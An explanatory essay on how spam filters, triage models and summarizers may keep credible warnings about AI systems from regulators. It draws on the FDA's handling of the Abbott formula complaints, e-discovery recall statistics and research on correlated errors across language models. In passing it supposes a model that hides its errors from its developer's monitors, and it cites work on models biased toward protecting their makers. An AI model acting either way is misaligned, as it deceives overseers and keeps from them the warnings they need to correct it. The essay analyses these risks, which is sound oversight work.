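# Automated Message Filters and the Loss of Warnings About AI Systems

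## Warnings, filters and chokepoints

Message filtering is the use of software to block, sort, rank or condense incoming messages before a person reads them. It began with spam and now includes programs that label a message's topic, estimate its urgency, route it to a desk or add it to a summary of the week's mail. Legislators, journalists and regulators rely on this software because they receive more messages than their staff can read. An engineer or outside researcher who found that an AI system was dangerous would write to these same people. The software might keep the warning from them, though it is not clear that they would do better without it.

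### Two warnings at the Food and Drug Administration

Offices can lose warnings even when no AI is involved. In 2021 a whistleblower wrote twice to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about safety at an Abbott Laboratories plant in Sturgis, Michigan, which made about 40% of Abbott's American infant formula. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, later traced what happened to both complaints in *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024).

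The whistleblower's lawyer sent the first complaint to the Department of Labor on February 16, 2021. Three days later, the department forwarded it to an FDA inbox dedicated to whistleblowers. The FDA's National Consumer Complaint Coordinator was responsible for monitoring the inbox, but that post had been vacant since January 2020 and people with other duties were covering it. One of them "inadvertently archived" the email, which stayed there for more than 15 months. Shastri (2024) recounts in *The FDA lost a whistleblower complaint about unsanitary conditions* that it resurfaced in June 2022 because a reporter asked for it. Abbott had already recalled the formula on February 17, 2022.

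In October 2021 the same whistleblower tried again, with similar allegations. This time the lawyer sent paper copies by courier to seven FDA officials, including the acting commissioner, and emailed copies to some of the agency's district offices. The paper copies did not reach the agency's leaders. *An Abbott whistleblower tried to alert the FDA* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, later told Congress of "an isolated failure in FDA's mailroom", probably caused by Covid staffing. District staff received the emails and acknowledged the complaint on October 21, and the FDA began planning an inspection. But the agency had no procedure for passing such complaints upward, and the acting commissioner did not see this one until February 14, 2022.

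Inspectors entered the plant on January 31, 2022, 102 days after the complaint came in. The HHS Office of Inspector General attributed the delay to the lack of an FDA rule on how soon an urgent inspection must begin, rather than to the mailroom. People who could act on the warning had it throughout this period, but the agency waited until December 7 to request an interview with the whistleblower and held it on December 22. It then postponed a visit planned for January 3 because Abbott reported a Covid outbreak.

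### What counts as a lost warning

For AI, a *credible warning* is a message giving specific, checkable reasons to think that an AI system or its developer poses a danger. The Abbott complaints were warnings of this kind about a factory. A warning can be credible without being proved. Inspectors found bacterial contamination, a leaky roof and lax safety practices at Sturgis, and the complaints deserved to be read even though the FDA never matched the bacteria there to those in the infants who fell ill.

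A *lost warning* is a credible warning that reaches an office but no person able to act on it. The February email was lost for 15 months. The October complaint reached the top of the agency late, which is a different failure. The term avoids confusion over "false positive" and "false negative", because a spam engineer would call a credible warning in the junk folder a false positive, while someone building a program to detect warnings would call it a false negative.

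*Triage* means sorting messages by topic, urgency or credibility to decide who reads them and when. The FDA's coordinator did it by hand. A *filter* is any step in which software triages, blocks, ranks or condenses messages before a person reads them. None of the failures with the Abbott complaints involved a filter in this sense.

A *chokepoint* is a step that most warnings must pass through and that no other route can make up for if it fails. The mailroom was not a chokepoint, because the emails bypassed it. The whistleblower inbox came closer to being one. The October complaint delivered the same allegations by another route, but eight months later and only because the whistleblower persisted. Whether a slower route makes up for the failure depends on the danger, and eight months is surely too long when a plant is shipping infant formula.

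Warnings can also be lost because a person reads the message and rejects it, rightly or wrongly, and fixing a filter would not prevent this. The auditors looked at 12 reports the FDA had received through its adverse-event database about possible harm from formula, and found that staff had not passed three of them to the coordinator. The FDA defended one of these decisions partly by saying that the report contained no contact information, although it contained a name and an email address.

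Censorship is intentional, so a warning that a filter loses by accident has not been censored. Ezell and Bucknall argue in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that AI developers may have incentives to "preclude, conceal, or distort" information about risks, and they draw parallels with the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. An official who set a filter to hide complaints about a favored company would also be censoring.

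Some warnings are never sent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had to choose in 2024 between signing a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company and risking nearly $2 million in equity. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

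This silence may well account for more missing warnings than any software does. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out six stages that an AI incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. Four of the six stages come before any message arrives, so even a filter that never lost a message would not affect them.

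### The path of one message

Suppose an engineer at an AI company emails a regulator from a new personal account. The engineer attaches test logs and says that a model about to go on sale hides its errors from the company's monitors.

The message first reaches the *mail gateway*, the server that accepts or refuses incoming mail. A gateway typically checks whether the sending server is authorized to send for the address shown, and scans attachments for malicious code. It may refuse the email outright, or deliver the text and hold back the logs. Without the logs, the recipient can't check the warning. A refusal at least tends to produce an error notice, so the engineer may learn of it and try another way.

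The *spam filter* then estimates whether the message is junk. According to Spam Resource (2025), a blog on email delivery, large mail providers combine machine learning with sender reputation, authentication checks and signs of how recipients engage with a sender's mail. An engineer who uses a new account to stay anonymous has no reputation or history of engagement, so this precaution could also make the message look suspect. If it lands in the junk folder, the engineer probably hears nothing. Mail software can also make the opposite error. Spam Resource describes a test version of Apple's mail program that marked phishing emails as important.

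A *triage model* then assigns a topic, a priority and a destination. An ordinary inbox shows why one might be useful. In *Why Can't AI Empty My Inbox?*, Newport describes an address where notes from readers are buried under publicity mail, and tries a tool meant to leave only the messages that need a response. That rule is sensible for a busy writer but could go wrong for a regulator, because a warning may contain no question or request for a reply. The model might also file the engineer's email under "opinions on AI policy", where a clerk counts messages for and against and nobody opens attachments.

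If the email survives that, a *summary* may replace it. The decision-maker then receives an accurate but useless page saying that several correspondents "raised concerns about AI transparency". An *omission*, where a summary leaves out something important from the source messages, is hard to notice from the summary alone. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* suggests that the next serious AI failure in government may look like "a helpful summary" that everyone downstream relies on. But summarizing can also help a message get noticed. The essay *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments*, on Schneier on Security, says that mass emails from advocacy campaigns make up as much as 90% of what constituents send, and that staff largely ignore them. A good summarizer, it says, would pick out the distinctive contributions and put them in front of lawmakers,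 and the engineer's email is one such contribution.

The last chokepoint is the decision-maker, since a warning can reach the right agency without reaching the right person. On September 20, 2021, the day FDA investigators began a routine inspection at Sturgis, the agency logged a complaint about an infant who had contracted a *Cronobacter* infection after drinking the plant's formula. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the staff reviewing the complaint did not know about the inspection, and the complaint system could not alert investigators in the field. The investigators learned of the case after the inspection had closed. An official who does receive a warning may still ask a chatbot how to interpret it. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* examines the risks of letting chatbots structure officials' thinking in this way. That influence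 comes after the warning has reached a reader, so it belongs more with rejected warnings than with lost ones.

Losses also compound across steps. If each of four automated steps passed 95% of credible warnings, and their errors were unrelated, about 81% would get through all four. The figures are invented, but they show how a low error rate at each step can produce a much higher one overall.

### The argument in four premises

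Nobody appears to have published the full argument that filters keep AI warnings from the people who could act on them. Its parts are scattered across work on AI oversight, hiring software and model bias, and a fair reconstruction needs four premises:

1. Offices able to act on warnings filter their messages automatically.
2. The filters lose some credible warnings.
3. The filters lose warnings about AI more often than comparable messages, or lose them in many offices at once.
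4. Neither other routes nor unaided staff would have caught the warnings that the filters lose.

The easiest premise to accept is that offices filter their mail, at least for spam. It is less clear how widely they use newer tools to screen it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that congressional staff use chatbots to draft amendments and suggest hearing witnesses, but neither task involves screening mail. Filtering also features in plans for better reporting. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a system through which AI agents and others could report incidents, with a way to pick out informative reports and prevent floods of spurious ones.

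Filters almost certainly lose some credible warnings, because no classifier is perfect. The important question is how large the loss is, which can be expressed as recall (the share of credible warnings let through) or as the elusion rate (the share of discarded messages that should have been kept).

The published work closest to these two premises is a simulation by Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. It models a supervisor who receives more reports of AI risk than it can investigate, with monthly averages of 25 from ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced testing and 5 from experts. Under one policy, the supervisor ranks each report by log(1 + *a* × *d*), where *a* is how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem and *d* is the damage it could do. This policy handled high-impact risks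 better than taking reports in order of arrival or at random, but the supervisor could neglect systemic problems that ordinary users had reported. That neglect discouraged those users from submitting later reports.

That result comes partly from the inputs. Cebrian and colleagues gave expert reports a damage scale of 500 and community reports a scale of 100, which more than offsets the experts' lower average accessibility score (about 0.29 against 0.71), so expert reports tend to rank higher. The simulation shows how a reasonable priority rule can deprive one kind of sender of attention. It cannot show how often real supervisors do this, and the rule would work the same way if clerks applied it by hand.

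The argument so far applies to messages on any subject. A filter that loses one message in fifty loses complaints about potholes at the same rate as warnings about AI, and the remedy is better mail handling. The third premise gives two separate reasons why lost messages are a problem for AI oversight in particular.

One risk is that the filter itself is biased. If an office screens its mail with a language model, a warning may be about the company that built the model. Finke and Casper (2026) come closest to making this argument in *Corporate Loyalty*. They note that developers have a commercial incentive to build models that protect the company's reputation, and that a model's biases recur identically across hundreds of millions of copies, whereas human biases vary from person to person. Their experiment tests how models discuss bad news about their makers, not how models sort mail.

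The other ground is correlated error, which matters even if filters have no bias against AI warnings. Suppose three offices each lose one warning in ten. If their errors are independent, all three lose the same warning one time in a thousand. If they run the same filter and it makes the same mistake everywhere, all three lose it one time in ten. The average number of losses is the same in both cases, but a sender who needs to reach only one attentive reader is a hundred times more likely to fail in the second.

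Hiring offers the best real data on this. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 3 million job applicants screened by a single vendor's algorithms. Among those who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. Using different vendors might not make the decisions independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models agree with one another more than they agree with the truth, and that the problem is worse among larger models and among models from the same company.

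Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting the same people out of everything, and conclude that critics have overstated the harm. They discuss decisions about people, in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine. Neither their conclusions nor the critics' automatically apply to warnings, because a sender can rewrite a message or make a phone call far more easily than a job applicant can acquire a new work history.

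That leaves the fourth premise, which I take to be the hardest to establish.

It depends on the *human baseline*, the warnings that staff would find or lose without a filter, and the FDA's record reflects poorly on unaided staff. Besides the archived email, the HHS Office of Inspector General found inaccurate data in 37 of the 63 consumer complaints it reviewed, and in 32 of those the FDA had not entered any planned follow-up. The FDA's own review of the episode (2022) described several complaint systems, some of them outdated, that were too poorly coordinated for staff to connect related reports.

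Other routes partly worked at the FDA. The whistleblower's second complaint got through by email, and a reporter's question brought the first to light, but only after the recall that complaint might have hastened. Anyone defending the fourth premise has to show that software loses warnings that people like these would have caught, and that a second complaint or a reporter's question would have come too late.

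## How to count lost warnings

Counting can help show whether software loses warnings that people would have caught. The best-developed methods come from litigation, where each side must search its own files for documents relevant to the case and hand them over. Lawyers call this electronic discovery, or e-discovery, and since the 1980s researchers have measured what such searches miss. The same measures can be used on an office's mail with little change.

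### Recall, precision and elusion

A hypothetical office receives 10,000 messages a week. Five of them are credible warnings about AI systems, and staff have time to read 500 messages closely. The office installs a filter that passes 500 messages to staff, including four of the five warnings, and discards the rest.

| | Passed to staff | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible warnings | 4 | 1 | 5 |
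| Other messages | 496 | 9,499 | 9,995 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The filter passed 4 of the 5 credible warnings, so its *recall* is 80%. It passed 500 messages in total, so its *precision* is 4 of 500, or 0.8%. One of the 9,500 discarded messages was a credible warning, so its *elusion rate* is about 0.01%. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) applies the elusion rate to legal searches, where it is the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

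The staff had time to read 500 messages, so a precision as low as 0.8% was manageable. The risk is that they become less attentive, since someone who finds only one warning in every 125 messages may stop expecting any.

*Accuracy*, the share of all messages that a filter sorts correctly, is the most familiar measure but the least useful here. The office's filter sorts 9,503 of 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A filter that discarded everything would sort 9,995 correctly and score 99.95%, but its recall would be zero. Its elusion rate would also look misleadingly good, at only 0.05%. When warnings are this rare, accuracy and elusion mostly reflect the rarity. Dimm gives an example from e-discovery in which two algorithms have accuracies of 98.2% and 98.6%, yet the first requires ten times as much reading as the second to reach 75% recall.

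### The break-even point

Without the filter, staff could read 500 of the 10,000 messages, or 5%. If they chose those messages at random, they would find on average 5% of the warnings, or 0.25 a week, and they would find none in about three weeks out of four. With the filter they find four a week, assuming for now that they recognize a warning when they read one.

If *W* of an office's *N* messages are warnings and staff can read *K* messages, random reading finds *W* × *K*/*N* warnings on average. A filter with recall *r* that passes *K* messages finds *r* × *W*. The filter therefore finds more warnings than random reading whenever *r* is greater than *K*/*N*, which is 5% in this office. *W* cancels out, so an office can work out its break-even point without knowing how many warnings it receives. Even a filter that lost nine warnings in ten would find twice as many as random reading in this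 office.

A filter needs higher recall to beat random reading if it passes more messages than staff can read. If a looser filter has 90% recall but passes 2,000 messages, and staff read a random quarter of them, they find about 1.1 warnings a week. That is far fewer than with the stricter filter, despite the looser filter's higher recall. To beat random reading, the looser filter's recall must exceed 20%, the share of the mail it passes. A recall figure therefore means little without the number of messages the filter passes.

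But staff choose which mail to read by skimming subject lines, recognizing names and opening whatever looks serious. If they find 60% of the warnings this way, the filter has to help them find more than 60% to be an improvement, not just more than the 5% they would find by reading at random.

How well people do this is uncertain. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite one study in which human reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80% and averaged 59%, and another in which it averaged 50%. Those reviewers were examining documents for a lawsuit, so a clerk skimming subject lines might well do worse. But a message headed "falsified safety tests" is easier to spot than a document that bears on a legal claim. The 60% figure is a guess, and it is on the high side for a busy office.

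Even a filter that clears this higher bar will lose some warnings that staff would have caught. Suppose the filter has 80% recall, skimming has 60%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 warnings, the filter loses 20, and skimming would have caught 12 of those. The filter also passes 32 of the 40 that skimming would have lost. The office catches 20 more warnings with the filter than without it, but a critic could truthfully point to 12 that it lost because of the software. Examples of individual losses can't show that filters make offices less informed, because that depends on the net figure.

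### Chains of steps and parallel routes

The 80% describes the triage model alone. A message must also survive the spam filter before it and a hurried reader after it. Suppose the spam filter passes 99% of warnings, the triage model passes 80% of what is left, and the reader recognizes 70% of the warnings that arrive. Together they pass 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 55%. Of the five warnings sent each week, fewer than three reach someone who understands what they are. (The three rates are invented; real filters vary widely.)

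Grossman and Cormack apply the same calculation to legal searches. If a keyword search, software and a team of reviewers each achieve 70% recall, the whole process achieves 34%. They recommend leaving out the keyword search where cost allows, because an extra step can only lose documents. An office that can't remove a step gains most by improving the worst one. A perfect spam filter would raise the 55% to only 56%, while a reader who recognized 80% of warnings would raise it to 63%.

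Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps fail independently. If every step would miss the same awkwardly written messages, the chain loses fewer warnings in total, because a message can be lost only once. With those three rates, as many as 70% of warnings could then get through, but the share could fall to 49% if each step loses different messages.

A sender can make up for losses in a chain of filters by writing to several offices. Suppose three offices each have a 55% chance of recognizing the warning. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one recognizes it is about 91%. If all three fail on exactly the same messages, the chance stays at 55%. Overlapping errors therefore reduce the benefit of writing to several offices, although they reduce the total loss within a single chain.

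Real offices probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all three use the same triage model, which makes the same mistakes everywhere, but their spam filters and readers make mistakes independently. The chance that at least one office receives the warning is then about 78%. Writing to more offices could never raise it above 80%, because the shared model discards one warning in five.

### How often language models fail together

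Offices that buy from different vendors would hope to do better than that. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how much better for the case of two models. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both fail is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the rate of shared error if the errors were unrelated, and the second is the amount that overlap adds. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on five sets of true and false statements. They used simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true, then counted how often two models both treated the same false statement as true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the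 correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, the rate of shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why switching vendors achieved so little. Suppose two triage models each lose 20% of warnings. If their errors are unrelated, both lose the same warning 4% of the time. This rises to about 8% at a correlation of 0.26 and about 10% at 0.36. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model loses only 15% of warnings, the figure falls to about 7%. On these numbers, buying better models protects a sender more than having two offices buy different ones.

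With three or more offices, the correlation between pairs is no longer enough to determine the chance that at least one receives the warning. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups of models with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all the models fail together. If each of the three offices has a 55% chance of receiving the warning and every pair has an error correlation of 0.39, the chance that at least one receives it could be anything from 70% to 85%.

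Researchers therefore have to measure joint failure directly. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

The 0.39 in the three-office example comes from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By Kohli's measure, the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators on the same material. People may have been divided on some of the 51 items, because Kohli deliberately included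 contested ones, but differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. If the same holds for mail, a sender has more separate chances with three clerks in three offices than with three models.

A simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* comes closer to the sender's situation. Language models rated résumés against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error accounts for only part of the gap.

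Other figures from this research matter less for filters. The same paper reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) puts the equivalent figure at 87% for 15 models. These percentages cover only questions that all the models being compared got wrong, and they measure whether the models made the same mistake. A filter that either passes or discards a message can lose a warning only by discarding it, so a sender needs to know how often all the models are wrong together. The Colombian results are encouraging here, because on 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 models was right.

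That study also found that a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Correlated errors make a majority vote less accurate because many models get the same questions wrong. But a sender who writes to 15 offices needs only one filter to let the message through, so research on voting panels makes the outlook for warnings seem worse than it is. None of these experiments used mail, and no one has measured how often several offices' filters would discard the same real warning.

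### Why losses are hard to see

An office can check its precision by looking at what arrives, but it can't check recall that way, and people who try tend to overestimate it. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of the documents they saw were relevant, and they couldn't tell from those documents how much they had missed.

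The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of the discarded messages. Suppose staff read 300 and find no warning. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a rule for such cases: if something has not happened in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. The sample is therefore compatible with an elusion rate of up to 1%, because at that rate the probability of finding no warning in 300 messages is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

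One percent of 9,500 discarded messages is 95 messages, but the office receives only five warnings a week, so the sample does not rule out the loss of every warning. If the filter had discarded all five, a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 85% of the time. Larger samples narrow the estimate slowly. Grossman and Cormack calculate that finding nothing in 1,600 documents leaves room for a rate of 0.23%, which here would mean about 22 lost warnings. To have a 95% chance of finding a single lost warning among 9,500 messages, staff would have to read 95% of them, which would defeat the purpose of the filter.

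Sampling the discards also misses warnings that people have read and misfiled. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, describes how 24 reviewers worked through 45,004 documents from an opioid archive, with software choosing what they read next. The usual check, a sample of the documents that the software had set aside, indicated that the reviewers had found 100% of the relevant material. A random sample of the entire collection put the figure at 64%. Reviewers had read the missing documents and marked them irrelevant, so those documents were not in the software's discard pile. An office that audited only its junk folder would likewise miss warnings that a clerk had filed under "general correspondence".

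*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article for e-discovery specialists, describes a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman, Cormack and others in which estimates based on discards alone overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but courts in the Uber and insulin-pricing litigation have also refused to accept a discard sample alone and required samples of the documents that reviewers had read. An office can do the equivalent by sampling all incoming mail, including what staff have already opened and filed. This finds more of the lost warnings, but with five warnings in 10,000 messages, the sample still contains too few cases.

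*Planted tests* work even when real warnings are rare, because the testers know exactly how many warnings they sent. An office could have someone send in 100 realistic test warnings and count how many reach the right person. If 80 do, the estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100)). Testers can also record where each message stopped, which gives a separate recall for each step. A hundred tests are enough to distinguish a triage model that passes 80% of warnings from one that passes 60%, but too few to show whether a spam filter loses 1% or 3%.

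Planting warnings also avoids disputes over what should have counted as one, because the testers settle the right answer before they send the message. Grossman and Cormack report that when two competent teams review the same files, each typically marks as relevant only about 70% of the documents that the other did. The Redgrave study used one expert's judgments as the answer key. The expert had marked 73 documents relevant, then changed ten more from irrelevant to relevant after seeing the AI tool's reasoning. Cameron points out that nobody could tell whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him.

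But the estimate's accuracy depends on the test messages. A hundred copies of one template are little more than a single test, because a filter will probably treat them all alike. The messages also have to resemble real warnings, so the natural models are warnings that officials are known to have received.

The known cases of lost warnings are a skewed sample, because a warning enters the record only if somebody eventually reads it. Treating them as typical would be *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that made it through a selection process. The archived email about the Abbott plant is known because a reporter asked for it after the formula recall had made news. A similar email about a plant where nothing went wrong, or from someone who gave up after one attempt, would probably still be in its folder. Lists of known losses therefore overrepresent persistent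 senders and dangers that turned out to be real. They may also overrepresent human mistakes relative to automated ones, since mail systems often delete junk after a few weeks.

The bias can then carry over into the tests. Suppose 100 people send warnings to an office. Fifty write polished technical reports, and the filter passes 90% of these. The other fifty write long, anxious messages, and the filter passes 30% of these. Staff see 45 polished reports and 15 anxious messages, and conclude that three-quarters of credible warnings are polished. If they then write all their test messages in the polished style, they will measure a recall of 90%, although the filter passes only 60% of the real warnings.

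## How spam filters and triage models lose legitimate messages

Outside testers regularly measure spam filters, and most of the commercial filters they test lose very little ordinary correspondence. The tests are less informative about messages from strangers with new accounts. They also don't cover triage models, which can lose a message after the spam filter has let it through.

### How a spam filter decides

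A spam filter starts with the sender's *reputation*, its record of past behavior. Iverson, who writes Spam Resource, distinguishes the reputation of the domain (the part of an address after the @) from the reputation of the IP address (the number that identifies the sending server). Both drop when recipients click "report spam" or when mail arrives at a *spamtrap*, an address that nobody uses for correspondence. The security journalist Krebs (2025) explains that mail to a spamtrap suggests the sender bought a mailing list or scraped addresses from the web.

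Organizations that run spamtraps, such as Spamhaus, publish blocklists of offending domains and servers. Iverson believes that Apple, Microsoft and Yahoo all use Spamhaus's lists, according to IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*. If so, a sender could lose mail at all three providers because of a single listing.

The filter next uses three standards to check whether the message comes from the domain it displays. Under *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sending server against the list. With *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that shows which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain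 in the visible "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

These checks establish where a message came from but not whether it is honest. An engineer or a criminal who opens an account at a large provider will normally pass them without doing anything further, because the provider handles authentication for its users.

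The filter next examines the message's text. A machine-learning model, typically trained on mail that users have reported as spam or moved out of the spam folder, estimates the probability that the message is spam. If that probability is above a set threshold, the filter treats the message as spam. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also loses more legitimate mail.

Scanners also open attachments, look for malicious code and check links against lists of dangerous sites. Attackers respond by moving the dangerous part further from the email itself. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a purchase-order email sent from a probably hijacked Microsoft 365 account. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and its short text looked like normal business. The attached Word document contained a link to a phishing page. Enough emails like this give filter designers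 good reason to distrust documents and links from strangers.

The filter then has several options, which differ in who can discover a mistake.

| Outcome | What the sender can notice | What the recipient can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary refusal | Sometimes a delay notice | A late message, or none |
| Permanent refusal | Usually an error notice | Nothing |
| Spam folder | Nothing | The message, if someone looks before the software deletes it |
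| Quarantine | Usually nothing | Sometimes a notice; otherwise only an administrator can see the message |
| Silent discard | Nothing | Nothing |
| Removal after delivery | Nothing | A missing message, if anyone had seen it arrive |

Filters can also remove a message after delivering it, which is probably the least familiar way legitimate messages are lost. An official might be unable to find a warning they glimpsed the day before. Microsoft (2026) calls its own version of this feature an increasingly critical backstop for threats that other products let through.

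Gmail also deletes spam after 30 days, according to Twilio's *Presidential Campaigns Are Not Hitting Their Mark With Their Email Outreach*. The Abbott complaint, which the FDA archived by mistake, would have been deleted from a Gmail spam folder long before a reporter asked for it.

### How much legitimate mail spam filters lose

The best recent figures come from Virus Bulletin, a testing organization that runs live streams of spam and legitimate mail through business email filters every quarter, according to its *VBSpam for end-users*. From May 2 to May 18, 2026, Răileanu and Luca sent 99,011 emails to 11 products in parallel. Of these, 97,781 were spam, 1,177 were legitimate and 53 were newsletters.

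Nine of the 11 products lost none of the 1,177 legitimate emails. Rspamd Premium lost two (0.17%), and the open-source version of Rspamd lost 39 (3.31%). The open-source version also let through nearly a third of the spam, while the nine products with no losses each caught more than 99% of it, so strictness doesn't explain the 39 losses. An office with a poor filter can therefore reduce both kinds of error by replacing it.

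A filter that lost none of 1,177 emails could still have a loss rate of up to about 0.25%, by the rule of three. I would worry more about mail from first-time senders, which the published results don't separate from mail sent by regular correspondents. If 5% of the emails, or 59, came from first-time senders, a filter that lost none of them could still be losing up to about 5% of such mail. The products with published results may also be better than average, since vendors choose whether to publish and about half chose not to.

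Two of the products, both from the company N-able, had identical scores on every measure, presumably because they share the same underlying software. If two offices each bought a different one, their filters would make the same mistakes despite having different brand names.

Marketing mail fares much worse, and its figures would be misleading for personal messages. In *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026*, Alaa reports data from the email company Validity showing that the share of mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft have special rules for bulk senders. In *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026*, Satish M (2026) explains that the rules have not changed since 2024 but that Gmail has enforced them more strictly since November 2025, with temporary and permanent refusals. In an older test, Twilio found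 21.3% of campaign emails in the spam folder of an account whose owner had asked to receive them.

Bulk senders write to many people who have forgotten signing up, and some of those people complain. An advocacy group that emailed the same AI warning to every legislator in the country might also draw complaints, but an engineer who writes once to a regulator doesn't have this problem. The marketing figures are therefore more relevant to organized campaigns than to individual whistleblowers.

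### The dispute over Gmail and political email

These loss rates don't show whether a filter treats one kind of sender worse than another. American politicians have argued for years about whether Gmail does, and they still haven't settled the question, despite having far more messages, money and lawyers than any whistleblower.

The main academic evidence is now old, dating from the 2020 US elections. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) signed up 102 new email accounts for messages from 236 candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. In accounts the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook sent 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones to spam. Yahoo also sent a larger share of Democratic emails to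 spam, by 14.2 percentage points.

To test whether differences between the parties' emails explained Gmail's gap, Iqbal and colleagues paired Republican and Democratic emails that were similar in features such as length, readability, capital letters and number of links. In separate comparisons, they matched emails by their vocabulary on six groups of topics. The gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

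But the researchers could not match the emails on everything a filter uses. They left out the sending server's IP address because, they said, both parties mostly used large marketing firms that filters were unlikely to penalize. They also could not see how other recipients had reacted to each campaign's mail. They acknowledged that the filters might have learned from voters who marked some campaigns' emails as spam, and said they had no reason to think the providers had acted deliberately.

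The conservative site Townhall describes a 2025 experiment in which Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, sent emails that were identical except for their donation link. The version linking to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, went to spam with a warning, while the version linking to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, reached the inbox.

If the account is accurate, the link must have made the difference, because the rest of the email was the same. But a domain's reputation depends on all the mail that contains it, and WinRed's was poor. Krebs reports that an Estonian company, Koli-Lõks, recorded nearly four times as many spamtrap hits from WinRed emails as from ActBlue's in the last week of July 2025. The head of SURBL, a blocklist company that had listed WinRed, told Krebs that its own traps showed the same pattern and that political content was irrelevant. The swapped-link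 test can't distinguish a filter biased against Republicans from a neutral one that penalizes any domain found in spamtraps, because both would flag WinRed links.

The spamtrap evidence is also incomplete, because Krebs gives the ratio of hits but not the number of emails each platform sent. If WinRed had sent four times as many emails as ActBlue that week, each of its emails would have been no more likely to hit a trap. The extra hits would still hurt WinRed's reputation, but they would be weaker evidence of careless mailing lists.

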